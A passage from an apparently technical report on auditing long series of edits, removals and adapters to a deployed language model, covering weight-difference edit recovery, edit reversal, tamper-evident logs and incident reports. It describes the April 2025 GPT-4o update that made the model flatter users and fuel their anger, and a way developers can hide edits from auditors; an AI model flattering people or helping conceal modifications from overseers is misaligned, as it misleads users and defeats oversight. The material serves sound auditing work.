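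For BOLD, ten of 50 hypotheses passed. The modified model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the ten hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The differences were slight, with an average AUC of 0.59, and they may depend on the judge. Across all three prompt sets, only one hypothesis passed with Gemini as the judge, and two passed with GPT-5-nano.

An auditor who had used only Persona would have concluded that the removal had no side effects. The results also can't show whether the removal worked, because few of the prompts concerned Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the prompts and that the pipeline may miss rare failures because it samples typical answers. The sampled answers were also short, at most 112 tokens.

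For the company's assistant, the public sets would be a starting point. The engineers should add questions closely related to the edited facts and removed books, legal and German prompts to test the adapters, and a sample of real customer questions. As with merged adapters, they should use every prompt format the system accepts.

### Finding edits in the difference between two sets of weights

An auditor with both sets of weights can look for edits without choosing prompts. ROME adds δuᵀ to a matrix, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Subtracting the old matrix from the new one and multiplying by *C* therefore gives

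(W′ − W)C = δkᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of *k*, the key of the edited subject, so an auditor can use the change to identify whom or what the edited fact is about.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to batches of edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For MEMIT, the number of independent directions in the weight difference equals the number of edits, and these directions together reveal the space that the edited keys span. The auditor computes a key for each candidate subject and measures what share of its length lies in that space. The candidates with the largest shares are probably the edited subjects.

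With batches of 10 to 100 edits to three models, this method recovered at least 93% of the subjects on average, and it recovered 99% after 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3. An attacker or auditor who could see only the two models' output probabilities recovered 68% for the same edits on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and 45% when the edits were made with AlphaEdit.

Sun and colleagues tried to find what each edit was about by testing a list of possible prompts and looking for those on which the edited model had become much more certain. For the 100 MEMIT edits, the correct prompt ranked first for 51% and in the top 20 for 94%. On ZsRE, the figures were 33% and 76%. The method requires candidate lists that contain the right subjects and prompts. An auditor checking a company's declared edits already has such a list. Extra directions in the weight difference could point to undeclared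 edits.

This would work best on checkpoints saved just before and just after a batch. Merged adapters add their own directions, and rounding to four bits changes the matrix in nearly every direction, so comparing f₂₁₆ with f₀ probably would not give a usable count of the company's edits.

A developer can also hide edits. Sun and colleagues mixed the keys of unrelated subjects into the update without changing its effect on the edited subjects. With a batch of 100 MEMIT edits, the true subjects' average rank among the candidates worsened from 51, about the best possible, to 394, while the edits still succeeded 96% of the time. A weight difference without recognisable edits is therefore poor evidence that nobody made any.

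The same traces create a privacy problem for removals. If a developer uses an edit to erase someone's phone number and publishes both versions of the model, an attacker can compare them to learn where to look. The attack recovered 74% of the original answers within 20 guesses for the 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. Other removal methods change the weights differently, and Pope and colleagues found the traces of the Harry Potter removal in the model's answers. With RMU, an auditor might check whether hazardous text now pushes the model's internal states in one fixed direction, but that is an inference from how the method works.

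### Detecting and reversing edits without the original model

An inspector may have only the edited model. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), classifiers trained on internal states and output probabilities could tell edited facts from unedited ones, for two models and four editing methods. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, calls the practical benefit of this kind of detection limited. The inspector needs known edits to train the classifier and a list of facts to check, and detection remains difficult for some editing methods.

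In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs no list of suspect facts. They trained the rest of a model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone, using 600 matrices with one known edit each. For ROME edits to Llama 3, the trained model named the new answer correctly 96% of the time, and 91% of the time for types of fact absent from the training data. For AlphaEdit edits, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, probably because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant.

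Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple components, sorted by size. A ROME edit adds one such component, which is usually large, so deleting the largest components should delete the edit. After the researchers deleted the 15 largest from edited Llama 3 models, the models predicted the original next token for 80% of the edited prompts and still predicted the edited token for 6%.

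The method also works on accumulated edits, but less well. After 1,000 edits in ten batches of 100, it restored 49% of the original answers in a Qwen model edited with MEMIT and 62% in Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit. It is designed to remove every edit at once, so it does not suit a company that wants to undo one bad edit and keep the rest.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reverse only selected edits. It shrinks individual entries within the large components instead of deleting whole components. The method learns which entries to shrink by making the model's answers about the chosen facts resemble those of a model without the large components. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced the desired next token in a test of reversing 50 of 100 ZsRE edits.

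| Editor | Mistral: reversed edits restored | Mistral: other edits unchanged | Llama 3: reversed edits restored | Llama 3: other edits unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95 | 93 | 73 | 87 |
| MEMIT | 97 | 85 | 47 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit | 97 | 90 | 41 | 49 |

The results for Mistral are good, but in Llama 3, reversing selected MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits failed to restore the original answer for more than half of them and damaged about half of the edits that should have stayed.

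Reversing a single edit does less damage. In one Llama 3 test with an editor called SimIE, the method restored the original answer 69% of the time and left 93% of the other edits unchanged. Simply editing the fact back with AlphaEdit did slightly better, at 72% and 99%. This test gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method, and neither is as dependable as going back to a saved checkpoint.

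### Comparing internal features

Adapters and other fine-tuning leave no list of keys to recover, but an auditor can compare the features that two models use internally. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the internal states of both models with one shared dictionary of features. If a feature is active in only one model, the auditor reads the texts that activate it and tries to work out what the feature represents.

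*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a Qwen model with a Llama model. It found a feature that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives only in Qwen, and a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Such a comparison can therefore reveal political differences that the auditor did not ask about. Earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models with their base models helped explain emergent misalignment.

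According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and the paper proposes a version designed to detect them. An edit to one fact is even narrower. For the company, a feature comparison looks most promising for the three adapters, and it is unclear whether it would work on 200 accumulated edits.

### Deletion from an external fact store

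Some systems keep facts outside the weights, which makes deletion much easier to audit. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied a model trained to look up facts in a database. They asked each question under three conditions: with the full database, after deleting the fact, and after deleting the fact and switching off the lookup. A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model still answers correctly after the deletion, but only with the lookup on, the database must still be supplying the answer in some way.

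Without the lookup, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times. With the lookup on, it still gave between 0.7% and 13.6% of deleted answers, depending on the database. For example, after the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States was deleted, the model still got the answer from another entry that named the city as the seat of the US government.

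The 13.6% comes from a small database that Raeesi and Roed filled with such alternative routes. The model had answered only about a third of those questions correctly before the deletions, so the surviving answers amount to roughly two-fifths of the number it originally got right. The 0.7% rate comes from the model's own database of 54.6 million entries. Raeesi and Roed tested only one small model, with 382 million weights.

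These deletions don't interfere through shared weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about accumulated edits. Its design is still useful for testing an ordinary assistant that can search documents. If the company removes a book from the weights but leaves a copy in the search index, customers can still get the text. The engineers should test every removal with search on and off.

### A worked audit of the 216 modifications

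There is some evidence on how several of these methods handle accumulated edits. Tests used ten edits for the answer-comparison pipeline, 100 for selective reversal and 1,000 for general reversal, but each test used only one kind of edit. None of them combined edits with removals, adapters or compression, except that the pipeline's case studies rounded both models to eight bits. An audit of the company's assistant has to combine tested methods, and nobody has yet tested the whole combination.

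If the company kept f₀, 24 monthly checkpoints, the last 16-bit model f₂₁₅, the adapter files and a dated list of requests with their test scores, the engineers could proceed as follows.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Repeat every past test still in force | Tested on long runs of edits and on up to three mixed modifications |
| Search for unexpected changes | Tested on ten edits and on one removal; inferred for a mixture |
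| Find when each failure began | Inferred |
| Leave out one modification at a time | Inferred for replay from checkpoints; reversal from weights tested, with mixed results |
| Test selected pairs | Pair tests tested; the way of choosing pairs inferred |

The results in the rest of this example are invented. Of the 200 edits, 170 are still in force. The engineers ask both f₂₁₅ and f₂₁₆ about each of these in three wordings, and repeat the 12 removal tests, the three adapter tests and the safety tests on both models. Nine edits fail in f₂₁₆. Six of them already failed in f₂₁₅, so quantization probably broke the other three. One removed novel also reappears in f₂₁₆ but not in f₂₁₅.

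They then asked f₀, f₂₁₅ and f₂₁₆ 10,000 unrelated questions. Model f₂₁₆ answered 2% of the questions differently from f₂₁₅ and 15% differently from f₀. The 15% figure includes two years of drift.

Next, they run the pipeline to learn what kind of drift this is. A direct comparison of f₂₁₆ with f₀ will mostly find German and legal drafting, because the adapters change so many answers. The engineers therefore also build a model with only the three adapters and compare f₂₁₆ with that. To check the method, they compare two separate samples of answers from f₂₁₆, where every finding would be false. Pope and colleagues' average API cost for the edited model was about ten cents per hypothesis. At that rate, 200 hypotheses cost about $20 per comparison, plus the cost of generating the answers.

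Suppose the pipeline detects that the assistant keeps mentioning one publisher in answers about other companies. To find the month this began, the engineers test the middle one of 24 monthly checkpoints, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five tests are enough. This search assumes that the fault stayed once it appeared, but broken edits sometimes recover. If some removals concerned personal data, the company may also have had to delete the older checkpoints.

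An average month contains nine modifications. The engineers go back to the checkpoint before that month and replay the month's modifications nine times, leaving out a different one each time. This requires applying 72 modifications, whereas leaving out each of the 216 in turn and replaying all the others would require applying 46,440.

Tests should replay the other changes rather than just subtract the suspect one. In the two-key store from the theory section, editing k₁ and then k₂ gave W = (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting the first update, (1, 0), leaves (−0.36, −0.48), which returns −0.6 for k₂ instead of the intended 0, because the second edit included a correction for the first. Replaying the second edit alone gives the right result. Subtracting an adapter causes the same problem if later edits compensated for it.

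If no single omission removes the fault, two modifications may cause it together, or each may be enough on its own. The engineers can test all 36 pairs of the nine modifications, but the whole history has far too many pairs to test. For the edits, they can compute the overlap p between every two of the 170 keys at the edited layer and test the pairs with the largest values. They should also test each removal with quantization, and with any edit about the same author. Each test compares four models built from f₀, two with one modification each and two with both, applied in opposite orders.

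Finding no problems in pairs of modifications would not show that the full model is free of them, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that results for pairs did not predict results for combinations of three. Any repair would be the 217th modification, so the engineers need to repeat the past tests and run the pipeline again before releasing the repaired model.

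## What has been observed in deployed systems

Developers of commercial models publish few details about their updates. Most of what outsiders know about changes to deployed systems comes from companies' explanations of their own failures, or from researchers who repeat a test months later. None of the cases documented in these ways involves a long series of fact edits or removals, but in several of them more than one change reached users at about the same time.

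### How developers change released models

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company updates a deployed model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each involved new post-training, the stage that teaches a pre-trained model how to answer people. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers. The model then generates its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in one updated model and evaluate it.

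This differs from merging because the engineers combine changes to the training process, not finished task vectors. If every update starts again from the pre-trained model, as the description suggests, old patches don't pile up in the weights. The procedure is then more like rebuilding the company's assistant from f₀ than like making successive edits for two years.

A later safety overview from OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra, also attributes the model's better alignment to improvements in training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The company ran regression tests with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) found in earlier testing. It also compared the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious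 misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI mentions no fact edits, unlearning or weight merging in these accounts. That is weak evidence that it doesn't use them, since incident reports and safety overviews don't describe everything done to a model, and it is no evidence about other developers. Practice is easier to observe among people who share open models, because they publish adapters, some of them faulty, for anyone to merge.

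### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update.

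The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

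Two changes that are each acceptable alone can together make training favour a flattering answer over an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and the flattering answer scores 0.6. Two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. This reversal happens even though the total is a weighted sum with no cross term between the signals.

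OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, so a lack of joint testing doesn't explain the failure. Tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

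Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well on such a test. OpenAI only partly spells out this problem, which is similar to that of reusing test questions and would not have been solved by a larger sample of users.

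Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before launch said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions, despite positive test results and user reactions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt that night (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message). The next day it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is possible only if the developer still has the old model, and it discards the good changes along with the bad ones.

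OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an extra test phase with volunteers.

OpenAI changed the model's training rather than making surgical edits, so the case doesn't show whether 200 fact edits would disturb one another. It is better evidence about testing. OpenAI tested the changes separately and together and still released the faulty model, because no test measured the property that had shifted. It is less certain that the shift required the combination of changes. OpenAI has not published results for models trained with one of the changes left out, and it initially blamed mainly an excessive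 focus on short-term feedback. The new reward signal alone might have caused most of the problem.

### Bugs that hid behind other changes

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. To serve a model, the operator sends each request to a server, usually adds a system prompt, runs the model on particular hardware, and chooses each token from the model's probabilities. A fault in any of these steps can look to a user like a worse model.

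In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes them entirely to infrastructure. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially about 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. The second fault sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

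The third fault appeared when engineers removed a workaround that had been masking a deeper bug. When a model picks a token, the serving software first finds the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, and a bug in that method sometimes dropped the most probable token. In December 2024, engineers had added the workaround because a token was occasionally missing. In August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

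Leaving out one change at a time, as in the worked audit of the company's assistant, would have been misleading here. Undoing the August rewrite makes the fault disappear, although the rewrite only exposed a bug that was already there. Such a test finds a change needed to trigger a fault, but the defect itself may be much older. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which removed the bug instead of covering it again.

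Detection took weeks partly because the three faults overlapped. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The company's evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline would have been hard to notice anyway because the faults were infrequent. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a 100-question test has a 55% chance of encountering it at least once, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only one point.

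Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests. He pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so it could not automatically pass or fail in later versions.

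A second case, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits, but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
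| A system prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code, in combination with other prompt changes |

According to these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. But the three changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The API (the interface through which other companies' programs call the models) was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that the model weights were also unaffected.

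An unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers didn't see it even when they tested the version that customers used. The bug had already passed human and automated code review, unit tests and tests of the whole system. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The prompt line had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a drop in any of the chosen evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% loss for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This leave-one-out procedure takes much less work for prompts than for weights because engineers don't have to retrain or replay anything. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model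 whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports have no control group. Nobody ran a second ChatGPT with the same users and all but one of the April changes, so claims about causes rest on each company's own reconstruction. The cases are also a biased sample, because a developer that combines twenty changes without trouble has no reason to write a post-mortem, and nobody writes one about a fault that goes unnoticed. We therefore can't use these reports to estimate how often combined changes go wrong.

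A company's explanation may change as it learns more. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status page for the first incident, listed two separate bugs as resolved. On 12 September the company added another model to those affected by the second bug, and the post-mortem five days later described three bugs. Such revisions are normal in an investigation, but an outsider who relied on the first notice would have counted too few bugs.

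Customers can do little to check such an account. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic writes that it began investigating in early March and at first could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use. Neither side can prove its case to outsiders without records of what the service returned at the time.

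### A bias test repeated after a year

Auditors can get such records by testing the service from outside and repeating the test later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a short founder profile, decided whether to invest and named an amount in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The study made 248,400 calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

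The main measure was the advantage of founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over those from less prestigious universities. Facchini claims only that this advantage is large and stable enough to track over time, not that it is unfair. It appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch. When six models each judged six pitches, it held in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction for multiple tests.

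Only one of the four models in the first round, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Its preference for prestigious universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the invested amount. It gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than white Americans in 2025, but no more than white Americans in 2026. A joint test of all nine measured effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005).

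No single effect passed the stricter test, which allows for the small number of founder names and the nine comparisons. An auditor could conclude that the pattern had changed, but could not say with confidence which part had changed. A further test ruled out a change as large as 0.20 in the university preference.

The October round is the closest thing to a control in this study because it shows how much the same model varies over five weeks. GPT-4.1's university preference was 0.38, almost the same as in September, but other models changed more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Since Facchini repeated the test on each model only once, a fall of 0.10 over a year could partly be this kind of variation.

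The cause is also unknown. The prompts were identical to the byte, so they did not cause the change. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change the output of the same model. But the 2025 responses contain no record of which model produced them, and outputs alone can't show whether the weights changed or only the way the model was served, so Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI had replaced the model behind the name.

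Providers had meanwhile introduced successors to the four original models. Facchini compared each pair on the same pitch:

| Provider | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor | Gap in standard deviations, original | Gap in standard deviations, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
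| Mistral | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The preference persisted after every model replacement, but its measured size depends on the unit. The gap in OpenAI's successor model was almost twice as large in euros but slightly smaller in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied more. For Mistral, the gap was smaller in euros but larger in standard deviations. An auditor whose test plan included only one of these measures could have reported an improvement or a deterioration from the same answers, depending on the measure.

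DeepSeek's successor also expressed the preference differently. Among founders who received money, the gap shrank from about 30,000 euros to 9,400, but the gap in how often founders from prestigious universities were funded compared with others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A regression test that measured only the amounts paid to funded founders would have missed the larger part of the bias. Only the OpenAI pair was measured on the same day, so the other three comparisons can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a year passing. The OpenAI pair's difference in university preference was not statistically significant after correction.

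Facchini also compared providers' stated notice periods with the notice they gave. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months for generally available models, and both gave three months for the models in this study. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Only these two cases allowed a comparison. None of the providers promised in their public contracts that a particular model would stay the same.

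Some changes have a public date. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog, so the old name now returns a different model. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. A customer who kept testing either name might see a change, but the earlier results would describe a different model only in Google's case. One person coded all these documents with help from a language model, and private contracts may contain stronger promises.

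### Why tests of model identity accuse honest providers

Several research groups have built tests meant to determine from a service's answers whether it runs the model it advertises. Customers might want such a test because a provider can save money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined six of these tests on coding assistants and found that legitimate changes in deployment make their results unreliable.

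All six tests collect answers from the advertised model in one standard configuration and then check whether the service's answers look the same. Lu and colleagues set up honest services that ran Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in nine configurations. Some configurations changed the system prompt, used official versions with 8-bit weights, or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Each test was supposed to flag an honest provider as dishonest at most 5% of the time. Every test exceeded that rate in at least one configuration, and three flagged every service that had reasoning switched off.

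Making the test more tolerant doesn't help, because legitimate changes in configuration can shift a service's behaviour more than alterations to the model do. Lu and colleagues measured, in standardized units, how far a service's behaviour was from that of the standard configuration. Three legitimate configurations had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5, while three altered versions of the model, including its official 4-bit version and one edited to preserve its behaviour, were only 1.7 to 3.1 away. A test tolerant enough to accept every legitimate configuration detected none of the altered versions.

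Collecting more answers makes false accusations more common. The honest service does behave differently from the standard configuration, so a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect that difference, even though it isn't a violation. With four times as many coding tasks, the average false accusation rate for the paper's own measures of behaviour during those tasks rose from 23.7% to 37.0%.

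The proposed remedy, CertClaim, starts from a list of every configuration the provider is allowed to use. The auditor records the advertised model's behaviour in each one and rejects the provider's claim only if none of these records matches what the auditor observes from the deployed model. Using the same evidence, this reduced the rate of false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%.

CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, such as the agent's behaviour during coding tasks and its answers to separate questions, and checks whether a single permitted configuration could produce all of it. Suppose a service's coding behaviour fits only the configuration with reasoning off, while its answers fit only the one with reasoning on. Each result would seem acceptable on its own, but no permitted configuration produces both. In trials with eight advertised models, the method distinguished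 honest services from substitutes with an average AUC above 0.99, compared with less than 0.77 for each of the older tests.

The same confusion could arise in an audit of the company's assistant if the engineers tested f₀ with one system prompt and f₂₁₆ with another. The prompt might then account for more of the difference in behavior than all 216 modifications. The engineers can avoid this by running both checkpoints with identical settings, but an outside customer usually can't.

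CertClaim also needs a trustworthy sample of the advertised model. For an open model, the auditor can run the public weights. For a closed one, the sample has to come from the developer's own service. The method can then detect a reseller who serves a different model, but it can't detect changes the developer made before the auditor collected the sample, because the modified model would be the reference.

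## Records and rules for re-evaluation

An external test can show how a service currently behaves, but not how its developer has modified the model. An auditor depends on the developer's records for that history and has to know how far to trust them.

### The record of one modification

A good record lets someone who wasn't there repeat the modification, check it and undo it, so it has to identify the exact weights the engineers started from. Engineers use a cryptographic hash for this rather than a file name, because people reuse file names. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If one bit of the file changes, the number changes completely, and cryptographers believe it is practically impossible to find another file with the same number.

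The table shows an invented entry for the company's 150th modification, which is its 140th fact edit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 150, applied on 12 May |
| Parent checkpoint | f₁₄₉, hash 7c1e…b09d |
| Resulting checkpoint | f₁₅₀, hash e45a…2f31 |
| Purpose | New chief executive of a supplier; replaces edit 61 |
| Request and data | Purchasing department, with the supplier's press release |
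| Method and settings | MEMIT on layers 4 to 8; software version and random seed; file with the edit's key and values |
| Test of this edit | New name in 0 of 3 wordings before and 3 of 3 after; its probability rose from 0.01 to 0.86 |
| Tests of earlier changes | Of 120 other edits in force, 118 passed before and 117 after (edit 77 broke); all 8 removals and both adapters passed |
| Unrelated questions | Of 2,000 answers, 3 differ from f₁₄₉ and 196 from f₀ |
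| Approval | Names of the engineer and of a second person who approved the edit, on condition that modification 151 repairs edit 77 |
| Way to undo it | Take the request off the list and rebuild from f₀; f₁₄₉ available until the end of the month |

The entry compares unrelated answers with both f₁₄₉ and f₀ because many small changes can add up to a large one. It also records the new answer's probability, which can fall long before the answer changes. The stored keys and values would let the engineers switch later to an editor that takes all past edits into account.

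Records of other kinds of modification need different details. For an adapter, these include the base version and the prompt template that its developer used in training. For an editor with lifelong normalization, the record needs the editor's running statistics. For a removal, the test results may be all that the company can lawfully keep.

Engineers should record failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a harmful edit passes the acceptance test 5% of the time and an engineer tries it with five random seeds, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once, assuming the tests are independent. A record of only the successful attempt would hide the failures. Engineers should also record the versions of the system prompt and serving software, since the Claude incidents showed that either can make a model look worse while its weights stay the same.

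### A log that exposes later changes

Someone who can edit a record can also falsify it, perhaps after a complaint. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, describe a log that exposes such changes. For each update t, the system stores a description of the update (mₜ), the hash of the weight change (dₜ), a timestamp (sₜ) and the previous hash in the chain (hₜ₋₁). It then computes

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ∥ H(mₜ ∥ dₜ ∥ sₜ)),

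where H is SHA-256 and ∥ joins two items into one. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone alters record 40, h₄₀ changes, and so does every later hash.

To test whether a program could detect tampering, the researchers created a log of 1,000 records, then deleted records, reordered them or corrupted a hash. In 20 trials of each kind of tampering, the program always found the first bad record, in about 0.04 seconds.

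A more careful forger would recompute all the later hashes after changing a record, which also takes a fraction of a second. The forged chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash. An auditor can detect this only if they already have the original final hash. The company should therefore send its latest hash to a customer, an auditor or a timestamping service after every modification.

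Keeping the log takes little time or storage. Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for a Llama model with one billion weights to predict film ratings. Writing a record at every step increased the time for 1,000 steps from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, which is 5.7% or 3.4 milliseconds per step. Nearly all the extra time went into computing hashes. Accuracy was 55.2% with the log and 55.4% without it. Each record took about 611 bytes, so one record for each of the company's 216 modifications would take about 132 kilobytes.

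Hashing takes longer when the weight change is larger, so recording a hash at every step would probably slow full fine-tuning more than it slowed this small adapter. Hashing once per finished modification adds much less work. A modern processor can hash a 16-gigabyte checkpoint in about a minute or less.

### What an intact log leaves open

An intact log shows that nobody altered the records after an outsider received the latest hash, but it doesn't show that the records were true. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a record, or at least whose key signed it, but the signed record can still be false.

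Li and colleagues assume that the provider makes its updates honestly but may later try to hide some of them. Their log would not expose a fully dishonest provider that trained a model in private and then invented a consistent history for it. They suggest combining the log with outside timestamps, secure hardware or proofs that a training run took place. The forging trials by Thudi and colleagues are a reason for caution about such proofs.

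A provider might also leave out a modification. The company's entry offers some protection because it contains hashes of complete checkpoints. The result of modification 149 must match the parent of modification 150, and the deployed file must match the last result. An undeclared edit would break one of these matches unless the company invented a record to cover it. But without the deployed weights, an inspector can check only that each recorded result matches the next recorded parent.

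A log shows when a company recorded a modification, but not whether the modification worked. Li and colleagues used an approximate method to remove a tenth of their training examples, then tested whether an attacker could recognise those examples from the model's errors. The attack had an AUC of 0.66 on the original model and 0.54 on a model retrained without the examples, where guessing gives 0.5. After the removal, the AUC was 0.59, both with and without the log. The model therefore kept more traces of the examples than the retrained one, even though the records of the removal were in order.

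Logs can also leak private information. Li and colleagues suggest logging a hash of each client's request, so that the client can't later deny having made it. If a request contains little more than a phone number to delete, someone may be able to recover the number from the hash. A ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash them all in under a minute. To prevent this, the company can add a long random string to each request before hashing it and store the string separately. Li and colleagues leave the wider problem of leaks from such logs to future work.

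### The history of the starting model

The company's log begins with f₀, so it doesn't cover the models and datasets used to build f₀. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) trace such dependencies in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* with ModSleuth, a system built on an AI agent. ModSleuth collects a model's official reports, web pages and code, lists the other models and datasets named in them, and works out which version each name refers to. It then records how the developers used each one, with a passage from the source as evidence, and repeats the process for every model and dataset it has found.

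ModSleuth calls a dependency direct if it affected the model's training or weights, for example by writing or filtering training data, and indirect if it only influenced development decisions, as a model used for evaluation might. Across four well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the original developers had not known about.

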